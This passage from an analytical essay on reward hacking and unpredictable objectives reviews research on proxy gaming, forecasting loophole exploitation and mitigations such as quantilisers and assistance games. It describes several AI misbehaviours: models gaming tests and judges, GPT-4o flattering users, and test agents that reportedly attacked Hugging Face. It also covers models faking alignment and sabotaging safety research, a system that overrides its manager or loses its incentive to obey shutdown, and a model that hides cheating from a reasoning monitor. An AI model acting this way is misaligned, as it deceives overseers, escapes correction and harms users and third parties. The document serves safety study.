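| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
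| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In the third case, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Networks above a certain size kept their cars stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the average commute became much longer. A developer extrapolating from the small networks would not have foreseen this, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

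Checking the correlation between the proxy and the goal would have warned of the problem in this case, because the correlation was negative. But it was usually positive, even for several proxies that went wrong. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller network, but every detector they tried performed poorly on at least one task.

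The count of five failures in nine depends on some debatable choices. The larger glucose networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who cares more about cost. The proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement appears safe in the table, but training an agent on it for longer eventually lowered the goal score. Pan and colleagues designed the flaws in the proxies, but some Riverraid agents also found a bug they had not planned, which kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

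The two experiments are compatible. A traffic agent has only a few good strategies, so its behaviour can change abruptly when it becomes able to carry out a new one. The language-model curves are averages over many prompts, so they can be smooth even if behaviour on each prompt changes suddenly at a different threshold. A developer who relies on the average could miss an abrupt change on the type of prompt that matters most to her.

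*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a capability can appear suddenly even though the mechanisms behind it developed gradually inside the network. It warns that tests of smaller or partly trained models therefore offer limited assurance about the final one. Researchers might get an earlier warning by looking inside the network, if they knew which mechanisms to look for.

### Forecasting reward hacking before training

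*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on an objective in a way its designer did not intend. Two papers from 2026 try to forecast it before training starts.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems, with a second language model as the judge. Some judges accept answers that contain no mathematics, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Training can reinforce such a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied the two rates. If the model produces a pattern with probability $p$, the judge accepts it with probability $f$, and each training step uses 256 answers, the pattern's *exposure* is

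$$256\,p f,$$

the expected number of times the pattern earns a reward in one step. For example, a pattern that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6.

These patterns occurred naturally in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers made them more common by adding them to the data for an earlier stage of training. They then ran 36 main experiments, 12 of which led to reward hacking. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12 experiments, and using the model's own rate alone identified it in 2.

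Lyu and colleagues also recorded forecasts before ten further runs. In four runs, they blocked one pattern, and the forecast was right three times. In the other six, they added only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the data, and correctly forecast which would be exploited first every time. The hacking began within the forecast period, but consistently before its midpoint.

The forecasts covered only the first pattern, but in three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern later took over. Once most answers contain the first pattern, an alternative that the judge accepts more often can start to replace it, even if it was too rare to matter at the start. A developer would therefore have to repeat the measurements as training proceeds.

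In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when hacking will become dominant, meaning the first step at which at least half of the model's answers exploit a loophole. Their models solved programming problems and could cheat by writing their own tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. SimHack tracks the probability that each problem leads to a correct answer, a hack or something else, and learns from earlier training runs how a reward for one answer changes these probabilities across all problems.

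Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to forecast when hacking would begin in eight new training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. The median error was 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs of the same set-up gave an error of 23.5%, because runs differ by chance and five are too few to average this out. When the researchers used the forecasts to choose the order of the training problems, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders.

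Deng and colleagues compared runs with different training set-ups and found that a model that hacks more often at the start does not necessarily become dominated by hacking sooner. Lyu and colleagues could rely on starting rates because they compared patterns within a single run.

A forecast can also be unreliable if it covers too short a period. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a method that forecasts how learning from an experience will change a system, and rejects the experience if the change looks harmful. The method did not reliably prevent reward hacking when it compared the system before and after only one update, but it worked better when it forecast over several updates.

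These results are good evidence against the strongest version of the no-shortcut premise, because a fairly small calculation predicted which loophole a search would find or when it would take over. However, the researchers already knew the loopholes. Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 known patterns, and SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems. Wang and Huang's distortion index is untested and covers only the qualities a developer has listed.

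An experiment in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) shows that a reward's effects are easier to predict when its flaw is known. The researchers added a bonus to the reward whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely", and the models eventually used it in nearly every answer. Models that reasoned before answering learned this sooner. When the researchers looked for flaws they had not planted, they found that the reasoning models used fewer bulleted lists and did not consistently write longer answers, but produced more bait to keep users engaged.

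### Loopholes in regulations

Regulations are a harder test, because nobody has a complete list of their loopholes. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems for *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They based 32 on real regulations, removing the changes that governments or other institutions had later made to try to close loopholes. They planted loopholes in the other 40, half of which were set in invented worlds.

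A language model received the rules, a role and a scoring scheme, and wrote plans to score well. Nobody asked it to look for loopholes. A second language model simulated each plan's consequences and scored the plan. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it and continued training.

In its plans for the real regulations, the system exploited 61.25% of the loopholes that the historical corrections had closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of those corrections. In a simulation of airline fares, for example, a plan included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. The matching seems reasonably reliable, since the automatic judge agreed with the human annotators' final verdict on 93 of 100 cases.

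Training explains only part of this result. Sampling plans from the untrained model, with no feedback, found 53.75% of the historical loopholes. On the invented worlds, sampling did better than training, at 60.6% against 52.1%. A developer could therefore have found many of these loopholes before training by reading enough of the model's ordinary plans.

The model may also have memorized some of the historical cases from its training data, since Liu and colleagues took them from public sources. But memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result, because after training on the real regulations, the best version of the model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than a model trained directly on those loopholes.

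The clearest support for the multiplication premise comes from a longer run, in which Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five of the real regulations. The scores mostly stopped rising early, but the system kept finding new loopholes throughout. Many of the added rules blocked the wording of a strategy but left its mechanism intact. After a few rounds, an observer could have forecast the score fairly well, but not which loophole would come next.

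This was a simulation with a fixed set of possible actions and no courts, competitors or angry customers. Liu and colleagues treat it as evidence for a mechanism and do not claim to measure real-world damage.

### An update to ChatGPT and an attack on Hugging Face

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with poor ideas. OpenAI said one change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

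The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

The flattery of OpenAI's models showed a failure to use available knowledge more than it showed that the effect was unpredictable. Researchers had known for years that people often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI had discussed the risk internally. The trial was a poor check because it measured users' immediate approval, which the new signal also rewarded. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the flattery as a sign that reward hacking persists despite many proposed remedies.

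A more serious incident followed in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

The general danger was already known, because programs had exploited their tests in much simpler settings, including digital evolution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) had also described a progression from flattering an evaluator to tampering with the tools and tests around it. But OpenAI could not have predicted from such general warnings which company its agents would attack. The agents' environment, meaning everything their actions could affect, turned out to include another company's computers.

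*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from hacking that exploits a poorly constrained environment, though it calls the boundary fuzzy. The GPT-4o update is an example of a flawed reward, which a better test could have exposed. The attack on Hugging Face depended on what the agents could reach. Deng and colleagues cite the attack to argue that developers can't assume they will fix every loophole in advance, particularly as training environments become more like the real world. They also cite a report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that loopholes had begun to appear faster than its staff could filter or fix them.

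### What training teaches beyond the task

An objective can also change how a system behaves in situations unrelated to its training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none on the same questions.

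Before publishing, Betley's team also showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Owain Evans, a member of the team, reported that the researchers found the real results highly surprising. Ratings of surprise are less precise than probabilities, but the researchers gave these before they knew the results, so they are some of the best evidence that experts failed to foresee an effect of training.

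In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where those methods worked. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and sabotage safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*, largely prevented the other behaviors, although the model still cheated.

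Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results and then tested an extension they had good reason to think would work. They first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents saying that cheating was acceptable, instead of telling it so during the training that followed. The treatment succeeded on three measures: afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, defended this view in debates and approved of its own hacks.

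Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating. The documents made the wider effects worse. After learning to cheat, models given the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined scale of harmful behaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that were not given them. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour, and that this outweighed the message that cheating was fine.

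Even inoculation prompting, the original remedy, may not work with every model. Jose and Stastny note that another group, using different models, found no measurable benefit from it.

These experiments are strong evidence that the effects of training can be hard to predict, but they provide little evidence about complex environments. Betley's model had no environment to act in during training, and Jose and Stastny used only 103 problems. The uncertainty came from what the model had already learned and how it connected new behaviour to old. Simplifying the training environment may therefore not remove this kind of surprise. Experts can also learn from such results. By the time Jose and Stastny ran their experiment, they expected cheating to have wider effects, but they were surprised that the remedy failed.

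### Surprises are more likely to be published

Published cases can't show how often objectives have unexpected effects, because people rarely report that a system did what they expected. Suppose developers release 1,000 systems and 10 of them have unexpected effects. If people report all 10 but only 1% of the uneventful releases, about half of the published cases will involve unexpected effects, although the true rate is 1%.

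Flawed objectives do not always lead to reward hacking in experiments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight standard language models in an environment with a known loophole, and only two learned to exploit it. Models that had not learned the loophole began to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning after the researchers first trained them on data that included examples of cheating. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, reward hacking never appeared in the runs without added patterns. Four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested also did no harm as the networks grew.

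The bias can also work in the other direction, because companies may not notice harm that their objective leaves out, and those that do may prefer not to publish it. If the parcel scheduler neglects the outlying estates, its records will still show an excellent delivery rate. By contrast, people noticed GPT-4o's flattery quickly because it appeared in conversations they could read and share.

Forecasting research also has a selection problem, because papers about methods that failed to predict anything are less likely to be published. Recording forecasts before a run, as Lyu and colleagues did for ten runs, protects against adjusting them afterwards, but it does not show how many other methods researchers tried and abandoned.

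### Does complexity make forecasts worse?

No published experiment seems to vary the complexity of an environment and measure the error in forecasts of a system's behaviour. The closest studies measure how often systems exploit loopholes. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five language models three puzzle games with known loopholes and made each game harder in five steps. For most models and games, cheating became more common as difficulty rose.

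A task can get harder without its environment growing more complex, though. The researchers made the word game Wordle harder by allowing fewer guesses, which adds nothing to its environment. Cheating can also become more predictable as it becomes more common. If a model cheats in 95% of hard games and 50% of easy ones, an observer can forecast the hard games more accurately.

Lyu and colleagues similarly found that models working on maths problems exploited loopholes only on hard ones, where honest answers seldom earned a reward and an accepted hack therefore had a larger effect on training. On easy problems, several patterns with high exposure did not lead to exploitation, so a developer who relied on exposure alone would have had more false alarms there.

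*MONA* (2025) tested a training method that limits how far ahead a system optimises. The test used a simulated task in which an agent could cheat by blocking a camera with boxes. Results were similar in larger and smaller versions of the environment. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the researchers could let the agent optimise further ahead without the hack appearing. The more complicated loophole was harder to find, which counts against the idea that added complexity always makes hacking more likely.

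Failures also occur in very simple environments. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested language models in small grid worlds that researchers had designed in 2017 to expose flawed objectives. Models with up to 14 billion parameters still pursued the proxy in ways that undermined the goal, and changes to their instructions or training did not remove the failure. It was easy to predict because the grid worlds were built to produce it.

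A direct test would train the same system in several versions of one environment that differ only in, say, how many of the available actions interact. Before each run, forecasters would write down the side effects they expected and how likely each was. The researchers would then need to look for side effects that no forecaster had listed, which is probably the hardest part to do well.

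## Ways to act without full prediction

The parcel company has to decide whether to run its scheduler, even though it may never have a full list of the effects on the city. The argument for unpredictability is strongest when a system searches without limit for outcomes that score well on a fixed objective and nobody can step in. An engineer can change each of these conditions, and each change reduces how much she needs to foresee.

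### Choosing at random from trusted actions

Under the search premise, optimisation selects the highest-scoring outcomes wherever they lie. The company can avoid this by using software that doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor proposed such a design, the *quantiliser*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the schedules human dispatchers write. It ranks these actions by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

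Let $D(a)$ be the probability that a dispatcher writes schedule $a$, and $c(a)\ge 0$ the harm it does, which the objective may leave out. The quantiliser discards the lower-scoring schedules and scales up the probabilities of the rest by $1/q$, so it chooses any given schedule with a probability $Q(a)$ of at most $D(a)/q$. Therefore

$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c].$$

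If the dispatchers' schedules have an expected cost of 0.001 and $q=0.01$, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1. The engineer doesn't need to know what kind of harm $c$ measures or which schedule the software will choose.

No method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantiliser. If a method chose some schedule more than $1/q$ times as often as the dispatchers do, the guarantee would fail whenever all the harm came from that schedule. Within that limit, a method gets the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring schedules as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantiliser does.

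A KL penalty gives weaker protection than a quantiliser. In the earlier example based on Kwa and colleagues, a policy made a freak answer $10^{13}$ times as common with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. A quantiliser with $q=0.01$ can have a KL divergence of 4.6, but it can't make any answer more than a hundred times as common.

This method scores lower than choosing the best schedule. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% of schedules average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a billion is about 6 above. Halving $q$ raises the score but makes the guarantee twice as loose.

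The bound also doesn't protect anyone if the trusted distribution is unsafe. Suppose one in a hundred of the dispatchers' schedules makes drivers speed past schools, and these are also the fastest schedules. The top 1% of schedules may then all be of this kind. Similarly, a language model trained on internet text would be a doubtful base distribution because some of that text describes successful fraud.

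Unmeasured benefits can cause trouble too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides the goal into the stated objective and an unstated remainder. If the remainder averages at least $-k$ over the trusted actions and never exceeds $c$, where $c$ is now a fixed number, the quantiliser's expected remainder is at least

$$-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

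With $k=0.001$ and $q=0.01$, this is $-0.1$ if $c=0$ but $-99.1$ if $c=1$. The dispatchers' average may look harmless only because some of their schedules do a lot of unmeasured good, such as giving drivers time to check on elderly customers. The quantiliser may drop those schedules and keep the harmful ones.

MIRI warns that quantilisers also behave poorly in repeated games. For example, three vans block a narrow lane if they all take it at once. Dispatchers send each van there independently 1% of the time, so the chance that all three take it is one in a million. If a separate quantiliser with $q=0.1$ routes each van, each may take the lane up to 10% of the time, and the risk of a blockage can rise to one in a thousand. A single quantiliser with the same $q$ that chooses the plan for all three vans keeps the risk to at most one in 100,000, but it has to rank whole plans, which gets harder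 as the plans grow longer.

Carey tested quantilisers trained on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one task the objective rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system that optimised it fell over. The quantilisers did better on the real goal than the optimisers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The tests provide little evidence about the theorem, because only one of the tasks, a pinball game, met its conditions.

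Random choice can help even without human demonstrations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that visits every state and then settles at random in one whose observed reward is above a threshold. The agent loses almost nothing on average if few states have a false observed reward. If 5 of 1,000 states have false rewards and 100 states pass the threshold, the agent settles in one of those 5 at most 5% of the time. If only 10 pass, the risk could be 50%, so this protection works best when good options are common.

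LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but best-of-$n$ sampling is a similar method that is practical. It can choose an answer $a$ only if $a$ appears among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability at most $nD(a)$. It therefore has the same guarantee as the quantiliser, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

### Finding a safe level of optimisation

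Limiting optimisation pressure can produce gains as well as prevent losses. Marklund and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. If some of these policies may turn out better than others, then however small the limit on a proxy's bits, some proxy within that limit achieves more than the contemporary value when optimised at some pressure $\lambda$. Under their Theorem 1, unrestrained optimisation of such a sparse proxy would be catastrophic.

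The KL-penalised system multiplies each default policy's probability by $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the policy's expected proxy reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a very small $\lambda$, the expected value to the designer changes by about $\lambda$ times the covariance between proxy and goal across the default policies. A very small $\lambda$ therefore helps if the proxy is even weakly positively correlated with the goal across those policies.

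The safe range can be narrow. Suppose half of the default schedules score 0 and are worth 0, nearly all the others score 1 and are worth 1, and one in a million scores 10 and is worth $-100$.

| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the bad schedule | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3,500 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | −0.45 |
| 2 | 99% | −99 |

The best level of pressure depends on the score of a schedule that the engineer has probably never seen. If that schedule scored 20 instead of 10, a pressure of 0.6 would already give an expected value of about $-9.8$.

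Theorem 3 does not provide a way to find the right $\lambda$. It also proves only that a suitable proxy exists, so the company can't conclude that its own parcel count would be helpful at any pressure. Marklund and colleagues mention two standard ways to limit pressure: a penalty for moving away from a base policy, and *early stopping*, which ends training before the system has fully optimised its objective. With either method, the developer still has to decide how much to limit the pressure.

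In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) look for the stopping point directly. They study best-of-$n$ sampling and two variants of it, and prove that as selection gets stronger, the true score either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for that turning point, and it found the peak for all three methods in their illustrations.

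As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative true score, which is too broad. Suppose answers in the bottom half by proxy score have a true score of 0 and the rest have a true score of 1, except that the top one in 1,000 have 0 and the top one in ten million have 1 again. The expected true score of best-of-$n$ is then 0.5 for a single answer, 0.99 for 10 answers, almost 0 for 10,000 and almost 1 for 100 million. For best-of-$n$, the theorem holds if the true score changes direction only once as the proxy score rises.

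HedgeTune also needs true scores for a sample of answers, which can be people's grades where they exist. A flaw too rare to appear in the sample won't affect its estimate.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how different the proxy and the goal can be. They treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward is then a direction in which value rises. Suppose the directions of the proxy and the goal differ by an angle of at most $\theta$. If training moves the policy at an angle $\phi$ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at $\cos\phi$ times its maximum rate. In the worst case the goal's direction is at an angle of $\phi+\theta$ to the movement, so the goal starts to fall once this exceeds 90 degrees. The rule is therefore to stop when

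$$\cos\phi<\sin\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate for the same amount of movement.

Karwowski and colleagues found that performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs in small simulated environments. Their rule prevented the fall every time. But it stops optimization as soon as *any* goal within the angle $\theta$ would suffer, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the developer sets $\theta$ too low, the protection can fail completely.

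Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. But if developers can't know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful, they don't know where to set the limit. A quantiliser partly avoids this problem because its limit depends on how much harm the trusted actions do, which people can sometimes estimate from long experience.

### Treating the objective as evidence

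Another approach accepts that the stated objective omits things and stops treating it as final. In *inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system treats the objective as evidence about the goal. It assumes that the designer chose the objective because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{objective})\;\propto\;P(\text{objective}\mid\text{goal, training environment})\;P(\text{goal}).$$

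Because the simulated depot had no rain, an engineer who hated wet parcels and one who didn't mind them would both have chosen to count parcels per hour. A system that recognises this stays uncertain about whether wet parcels matter, whereas a literal optimiser treats them as harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robot whose designer had planned for grass and dirt but not lava. The system that took its objective literally crossed the lava, while the one that was uncertain about its objective went around it. The uncertain system also planned cautiously, and might have crossed the lava otherwise. However, a system that avoids everything unfamiliar will also miss opportunities.

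In an *assistance game*, the system can also learn about the goal from a person while it works. Suppose a fast schedule leaves parcels in the rain. The fast schedule is worth 10 to the company if wet parcels don't matter and $-40$ if they do, while the ordinary schedule is worth 0. Asking the manager takes time, which lowers the value of either schedule by 1, and she always answers correctly.

| Probability that wet parcels matter | Use the fast schedule | Use the ordinary schedule | Ask first |
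|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 0 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| 30% | −5 | 0 | 6 |
| 95% | −37.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The software should ask when the probability is between 2.5% and 90%. If nobody is available to answer, it should hold back when the probability is above 20%. The engineer doesn't have to program either behaviour separately, because both follow from the uncertainty.

But they follow only if the system has a good model of the manager. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that wet parcels matter. It believes that she would object to the fast schedule 90% of the time if they matter and 20% of the time if they don't. After she objects, the probability rises to only 4.3%, and the fast schedule still has an expected value of 7.8, so the system overrides her. If she objects only when wet parcels matter, the system has made a serious mistake even though it reasoned correctly from its assumptions.

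Carey made a similar criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that errors in the system's model can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. A system can also fail to ask what a person wants because its list of possible goals is incomplete. If it has no concept of a wet parcel, it can't be uncertain about whether the person minds one, so it won't ask. The omission premise then applies to the system's model of the person instead of the objective.

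Until recently, researchers had studied assistance games only in simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, used a building task in the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. The assistant predicted what the user was trying to build and planned its actions while still uncertain about the goal. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or standard reinforcement learning, and human participants needed fewer actions with its help. This is good evidence that such a system can be useful without listing every goal. But a misplaced block is easy to see and remove, so the experiment provides little evidence about mistakes that do serious harm.

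Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the proxy as the system interacts with its designer. She could then specify much less, because she would not have to rank outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. Picking one of 1,000 attainable plans takes only 10 bits, compared with the millions she may have to specify in advance under Theorem 1. She must still be able to judge the plans, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when continual updating would prevent a catastrophe.

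### Correcting mistakes as they appear

A controller doesn't need to foresee everything if errors are visible, develop slowly and can be reversed. The pinball player could keep control without predicting the whole game because she looked again after every bounce. The company could run its scheduler, watch the results and correct it. This works around the no-shortcut premise because the company runs the system instead of computing its behaviour in advance.

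Visibility is often the hardest condition to meet. If each harmful event has a probability $v$ of leading to a report, the company will receive its first report after an average of $1/v$ events. If half the customers who receive a ruined book complain, the company will learn of the problem after about two ruined books. If one delayed bus passenger in a thousand works out that a parcel van was to blame and reports it, about a thousand passengers will be delayed before the company finds out.

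Optimisation can also make errors less visible. If complaints reduce the score, a search will favour harms that nobody complains about. In Marklund and colleagues' power-grid example, the coding agent even modifies the simulator that would have revealed its mistake. Maier and colleagues argue that strong optimisation generally favours resistance to control, because restrictions rule out some high-scoring actions. This concern applies only to systems that can affect their own supervision, so it doesn't apply to a route planner with no access to the complaints database.

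Whether an error grows slowly enough to correct depends on how quickly people respond. If a problem doubles every day, a daily check catches it at twice its original size, while a weekly check catches it at 128 times that size. A system that acts in milliseconds can do a great deal of harm between human checks.

Some errors can't be reversed, no matter how quickly people respond. The company can replace a wet book, but it can't undo a fatal accident, and nobody could remove the cane toads from Queensland.

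*Staged deployment* is meant to secure these conditions by releasing a system to a small group first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a flaw harms one delivery in a thousand, and the company takes two days to stop the scheduler after the first report. In that time, a pilot with 1,000 deliveries a day will have about 2 more harmful deliveries, while a city with 100,000 a day will have about 200. The pilot lets the company react before the harm becomes large.

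A pilot helps much less with the other conditions. Like any small test, it will probably miss a rare flaw or a reaction that appears only at full scale. A pilot will probably have fewer irreversible accidents, but any that happen still can't be undone.

OpenAI did not catch the flattery in its GPT-4o update during a small trial, but it could correct the problem quickly because users could see it and the old version was still available. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, the system kept finding new loopholes as the researchers closed old ones. Correcting known errors can therefore be worthwhile for a long time without making the next error easier to predict.

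### Judging actions as well as outcomes

Theorem 1 applies only to objectives that score outcomes. A developer can instead score actions, most simply by training the system to imitate people. If the scheduler writes the same schedules as a good dispatcher, its effects will be roughly those of having another dispatcher. The company may not be able to list those effects either, but it has years of experience with them.

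In Carey's analysis, imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee when the unstated part of the goal can be arbitrarily good or bad. But the guarantee holds only if the imitation is accurate. If a system departs from what the dispatcher would do in 1% of its decisions, it has a 63% chance of departing at least once in 100 decisions, and that departure may put it in a situation she never demonstrated how to handle.

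*Process-based feedback* gives the system more freedom. A supervisor judges each step as the system takes it, without waiting for the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, compared a reward model trained on people's grades for each step of a mathematical solution with one trained on whether the final answer was correct. When each model chose among many solutions to a problem, the first chose a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems and the second for 72.4%. Judging steps can therefore improve results as well as safety, at least when people can recognise a good step.

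*MONA* (2025) tests a method that combines an overseer's judgements with a short planning horizon. The overseer scores each action by how good she expects its consequences to be, and the agent doesn't learn from what happens later. The agent therefore isn't rewarded for preparing a trick that works only several steps later, such as blocking a camera, unless she approves of the preparation. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, performance on the intended goal also fell less when the planning horizon was shorter.

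The supervisor's judgement is still a proxy, and a system can learn to exploit it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model that wrote out its reasoning before it acted, and penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate but hid its intention in what it wrote, which made the cheating harder to detect.

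The main drawback of judging actions is that the system may never use methods its designers don't know. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer could use an objective that scores outcomes to reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. This isn't possible with imitation, and it is possible with process-based feedback only if the supervisor can recognise a promising step.

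In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake. Its developers reported that AlphaGo had estimated the probability of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. A good imitator of human players would almost never have played it, and a quantiliser based on human moves with $q=0.01$ would have played it at most 1% of the time. A supervisor grading each move might well have marked it down, but she might have approved it if AlphaGo could have explained the idea behind it, since people can often follow a good plan they would not have thought of.
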